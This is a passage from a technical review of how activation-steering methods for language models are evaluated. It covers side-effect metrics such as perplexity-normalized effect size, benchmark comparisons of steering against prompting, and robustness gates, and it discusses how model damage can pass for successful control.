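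The main experiment used weak edits, at most half the natural difference between the instructions, so little specificity was possible. At one and two times the natural difference, the pairs still reached no more than about a sixth of the separation that the instructions produced. There were only eight test situations, although 24 more gave the same result for the main configuration. The method can distinguish some vectors, such as those built in the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. Each moved answers toward its own tone, and at twice the natural difference their specificity reached 1/12 in all three models.

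## Telling a changed behavior from a damaged model

A steering vector can outperform every matched control and still damage the model, and the damage can look like success, especially when the aim is to suppress a behavior. Suppose a model complies with 40 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the rest. Steering then makes a random half of its replies incoherent and leaves the others unchanged. Compliance falls to about 20 in 100 because the incoherent replies contain no harmful instructions, and a judge who checks only for compliance would report that steering halved it.

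Counting unusable replies separately gives 20 compliant replies, 30 refusals and 50 unusable ones, so the compliance rate among usable replies is still 40 percent. This correction works only because the damage was random. If the edit had mostly garbled replies that would otherwise have complied, the rate among usable replies would also have fallen. Counting refusals is safer, since they should have risen if steering had worked, but they fell from 60 to 30.

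Damage can also inflate a behavior's score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* instructs its judge to ignore grammar, coherence and fluency when scoring concept expression, so repeated words on the right topic could earn full marks. This is why AxBench scores fluency and relevance separately. Off-target KL cannot replace these scores because it measures how far predictions move, not whether they get worse.

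### Charging for lost fluency

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Experimenters can have an unsteered model score the steered model's replies, but this may miss obvious damage, because a reply that repeats one phrase soon becomes easy to predict and can have low perplexity. They can instead have the steered model score existing text, which avoids the repetition problem but penalizes intended changes. For example, a model steered toward humor should assign lower probability to sober answers, however well it writes.

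Von Rütte and colleagues chose the second option and measured perplexity on 128 high-quality conversations. They then divided the change in the concept by the relative change in perplexity:

PNE(α) = (p(α) − p(0)) / (PPL(α) / PPL(0))

Let p(α) denote the share of replies in which a classifier finds the concept at steering strength α. Dividing the change in this share from the unsteered model by the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity gives a score for each strength. Raising the share from 30 to 80 percent while doubling the perplexity gives 0.50/2 = 0.25. Raising it only to 60 percent, with a 10 percent increase in perplexity, gives 0.30/1.1 ≈ 0.27. The perplexity-normalized effect size (PNES) is the difference between the highest and lowest scores across all strengths, positive and negative.

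Von Rütte and colleagues note that taking those extremes directly from the data is unreliable, because at high strengths the model writes "gibberish" on which the concept classifier can fail. They instead fit a smooth curve, assuming that the effect levels off as strength grows and that the logarithm of perplexity rises with α². The result depends on those assumptions and on the classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 82 percent for creativity to 99 percent for compliance.

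A more basic flaw in the formula is that it gives the same score, zero, to no edit and to an edit that ruins the model's fluency without affecting the concept. A high score also doesn't mean the vector controls what its designers intended. The appropriateness vectors, which turned out to control compliance, reached the study's highest PNES, 1.00, when scored on compliance, but no more than 0.41 when scored on appropriateness.

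### Comparing methods across strengths

PNES reduces a range of strengths to one number. Many comparisons use only one strength per method, which is worse, because strength values aren't on a common scale across methods. One method in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* ran at strengths from 0.04 to 1 and another at strengths up to 500. Even if two teams use the same vector, the one that applies it at a lower strength can report fewer side effects and the other a larger effect, although their methods are identical. Plotting the effect against the damage at every strength would put both results on the same curve. A method is clearly better only if it produces more of the behavior with no more damage.

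SteerScope, the test suite that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced in October 2026, makes this comparison for 23 methods in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The methods include prompting and fine-tuning. Of its 15 metrics, one measures how strongly a reply expresses the target concept, and three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

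- relevance to the instruction and fluency
- accuracy in knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness
- two kinds of social bias
- success of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and refusal of harmless requests

The composite side effect averages the losses on these eleven metrics, each divided by the metric's range. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10 percent of the range.

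No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without a larger composite side effect. The strongest rival was A-PSR, which learns an edit at every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. A separate test on 50 concepts shows the trade-off in more detail. These are the 9B model's results on English prompts, with each method at the strength that maximized its AxBench-style overall score:

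| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Mean difference, shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

All figures are on two-point scales. A-PSR produced stronger expression of the concept than prompting did, but also more damage, which someone who needs the stronger expression might accept. Mean-difference steering is harder to defend, because it had less effect than the prompt written for the concept and did more damage.

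The result doesn't depend much on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. In 99.8 percent of draws for the 2B model and 99.9 percent for the 9B model, no other method did. Those figures fell to 89 and 92 percent when most of the weight was on a few metrics.

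The composite may even understate the damage from strong steering. Garbled text counts as neither a harmful answer nor a refusal, and random answers to questions about social groups favor no group, so four of the eleven metrics can improve as a model breaks down. Consistent with this, the methods' rankings on false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with their rankings on most other metrics. The composite therefore probably favors heavily steered models, and correcting for this would strengthen the case for prompting.

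Damage can also grow while the target score stays the same. With mean-difference steering in the 2B model, concept expression rose by 0.31 on English prompts and by the same amount on average across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Judged by that score alone, the method worked as well in those languages as in English. But the average loss of relevance was 0.61 in those languages, compared with 0.27 in English, and the average loss of fluency was 0.58, compared with 0.26.

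These findings come from two small models in one family. Single-layer methods always edited layer 20, which is about 77 percent of the way through the 2B model but only 48 percent through the 9B, so differences between the models may reflect depth as well as size. GPT-4o-mini judged concept, relevance and fluency in replies of at most 128 tokens. The study has no human ratings of its own and relies on AxBench's small human check of that judge. Most targets were subjects to mention, which is easy to request in a prompt. Prompting might have a smaller advantage for a behavior such as sycophancy.

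### Sparse autoencoder features chosen more carefully

The weak result for sparse autoencoders agrees with AxBench, where Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperformed them. In a 2026 reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen argue that well-chosen autoencoder features can outperform those baselines. Whether this changes the ranking depends on how they choose the features and how much the baselines are tuned.

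SteerScope doesn't refute the reply, because it doesn't choose features by their effect on the model's output. It picks a feature either because the feature's description matches the concept or because its activity best separates examples with the concept from examples without it. On English prompts in the 9B model, steering with features chosen in these two ways raised the overall score by 0.08 and 0.07, compared with 0.35 for the mean difference. But a feature that detects a concept well may steer poorly, so choosing features by their effect on generated text could give a better result.

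Such a search also creates an advantage unrelated to sparse autoencoders. Suppose 20 candidate features work equally well, and noise gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of them will appear about 0.09 better than average by chance. The final comparison therefore needs new prompts and a similar search over layers, strengths and training examples for the mean difference. Clamping a feature, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, also varies the strength from token to token. If a clamped feature beats a fixed mean-difference vector, the cause might be this varying strength rather than the feature.

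The mean difference is also a weak baseline. On the same prompts, the prompt written for each concept raised the overall score by 1.03. That score covers only concept, relevance and fluency, so a higher score wouldn't show whether knowledge, mathematics or safety had changed.

### How many operating points survived

The operating points in *How Far Can You Steer?* cover 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction at each loss budget. For each point, the lower 95 percent confidence bound on the change in accuracy had to stay within the budget on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). When the study repeated the tests on new questions, a point survived if its behavioral gain was reliably above zero and all three benchmarks again stayed within the budget.

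| Loss budget | Combinations where steering was allowed | Survived | Share of those allowed | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

With a 1-point budget for capability loss, no acceptable steering strength improved the behavior in 32 combinations, so the procedure left the model unsteered in those cases. Of the other 24 combinations, 23 kept their behavioral gain, but only nine stayed within the loss budget.

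Failing the 1-point test doesn't prove that the model lost a full point. Suppose steering changes 4 percent of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse. Average accuracy stays the same, but the lower confidence bound on the change is still about −1 point. According to the study, such uncertainty may explain some of the failures. Selection probably contributed too, because some steering settings qualified by doing well by chance on the first set of questions.

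The study also tested the 3-point operating points on abilities that the budget didn't cover. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by an average of 6.63 percent, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. In the formula of von Rütte and colleagues, that rise in perplexity would lower the score by only about 6 percent, so a measure of fluency can miss a serious loss of ability.

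The size of the math loss is uncertain. Only 14 of the 56 confidence intervals support a decrease, and the other 42 include zero. Each test used 64 questions, so if steering changed a fifth of the answers, the interval would extend about 11 points either way. All 56 tests used the same questions, so averaging their results reduces the uncertainty less than it would if the tests were independent. The results support the conclusion that steering often hurt arithmetic, but not that a typical operating point lowers the math score by 10 points.

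One likely reason for the gap is that the three protected benchmarks score answers the experimenter supplies, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, where one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

In free generation, some steered replies still hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure that a one-token test can't detect. The study collected 288 triplets, each containing replies to one prompt with the vector subtracted, without steering and with the vector added. The failure occurred in 12 triplets, all from Llama 3.1 8B. It occurred on seven of 24 prompts when steering reduced refusal and on five of 24 when steering increased hallucination. The unsteered model had no such failures.

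The study removed those 12 triplets before judging. This kept the comparisons paired, but it also left some of the worst outputs out of the average scores for refusal and hallucination. For Llama 3.1, the reported effect of reducing refusal covers only the 17 prompts on which the model could finish its answer, so it should appear alongside the failure rate of 7 in 24.

### Three gates at one fixed strength

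Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, combine tests of control, side effects and robustness. They fix one strength per method and model, on the grounds that a deployed system can't be retuned for every prompt. Each method then faces three tests, which they call gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | Average probability of the target answer at least 0.70 and up by at least 0.15; accuracy up by at least 5 points; variance of the effect across questions at most 0.02 |
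| Utility | Average accuracy on general benchmarks down by no more than 2 points |
| Robustness | Target probability under the worst stress test at least 80 percent of its ordinary value |

The stress tests include giving the model a role, adding a conflicting instruction, relabeling the options from A and B to 1 and 2, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. Another test rebuilds the vector from a tenth of the examples.

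Ding and colleagues report "illusory controllability". They don't define the phrase formally, but they seem to use it for steering that looks effective on ordinary prompts and fails these stricter tests. They tested CAA and inference-time intervention on refusal in four models, and all eight combinations of method and model failed the control gate. CAA passed the utility gate in every model, while inference-time intervention passed it in none. Only CAA in Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate.

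Steering can have an effect and still fail the control gate. In Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA raised the average probability of refusing from 0.65 to 0.77, a gain of 0.12 when the gate requires 0.15. In Gemma 7B, it raised the probability from 0.42 to 0.58, which was a large enough gain, but the final probability was below the required 0.70.

The robustness result depends heavily on Base64. With encoded questions, the target probability fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 in every combination, close to chance for two answers. The models probably couldn't read the questions, in which case the test reveals little about steering. Gemma 7B passed with CAA because its ordinary score was only 0.58, so 0.48 was still 83 percent of it. A method that reaches the 0.70 required by the control gate and then drops to 0.50 keeps only 71 percent of its score, so it can't pass both gates unless the model can decode Base64.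 Without the Base64 test, seven of the eight combinations would pass the robustness gate.

A better test would compare steered and unsteered models under the same stress. If both fall to 0.50, the model can no longer follow the question, but if only the steered model's advantage disappears, the steering is brittle. The hallucination results for Llama 2 7B Chat can't settle this, because the model's ordinary hallucination and corrigibility scores are identical for all four methods and without steering. One set was probably copied by mistake.

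The utility gate provides clearer evidence of damage. In Llama 2 7B Chat, steering toward refusal with inference-time intervention lowered average benchmark accuracy by 11 points, while CAA raised it by 1.5. However, Ding and colleagues chose each strength to maximize control, with no limit on lost capability. With results at only that strength, we can't rule out that inference-time intervention would have passed the gate at a lower one.

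Their benchmark results also show how damage can look like improvement. Steering with a vector based on principal components lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy by 20 points on RACE, a reading test, but raised it by almost 4 points on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The unsteered model scored only about 32 percent on GLUE, where most tasks have two possible answers, so even a shift toward guessing could have raised its score. All the tests in *FaithSteer-BENCH* are multiple choice, so a model that could no longer write a coherent paragraph might still pass them.
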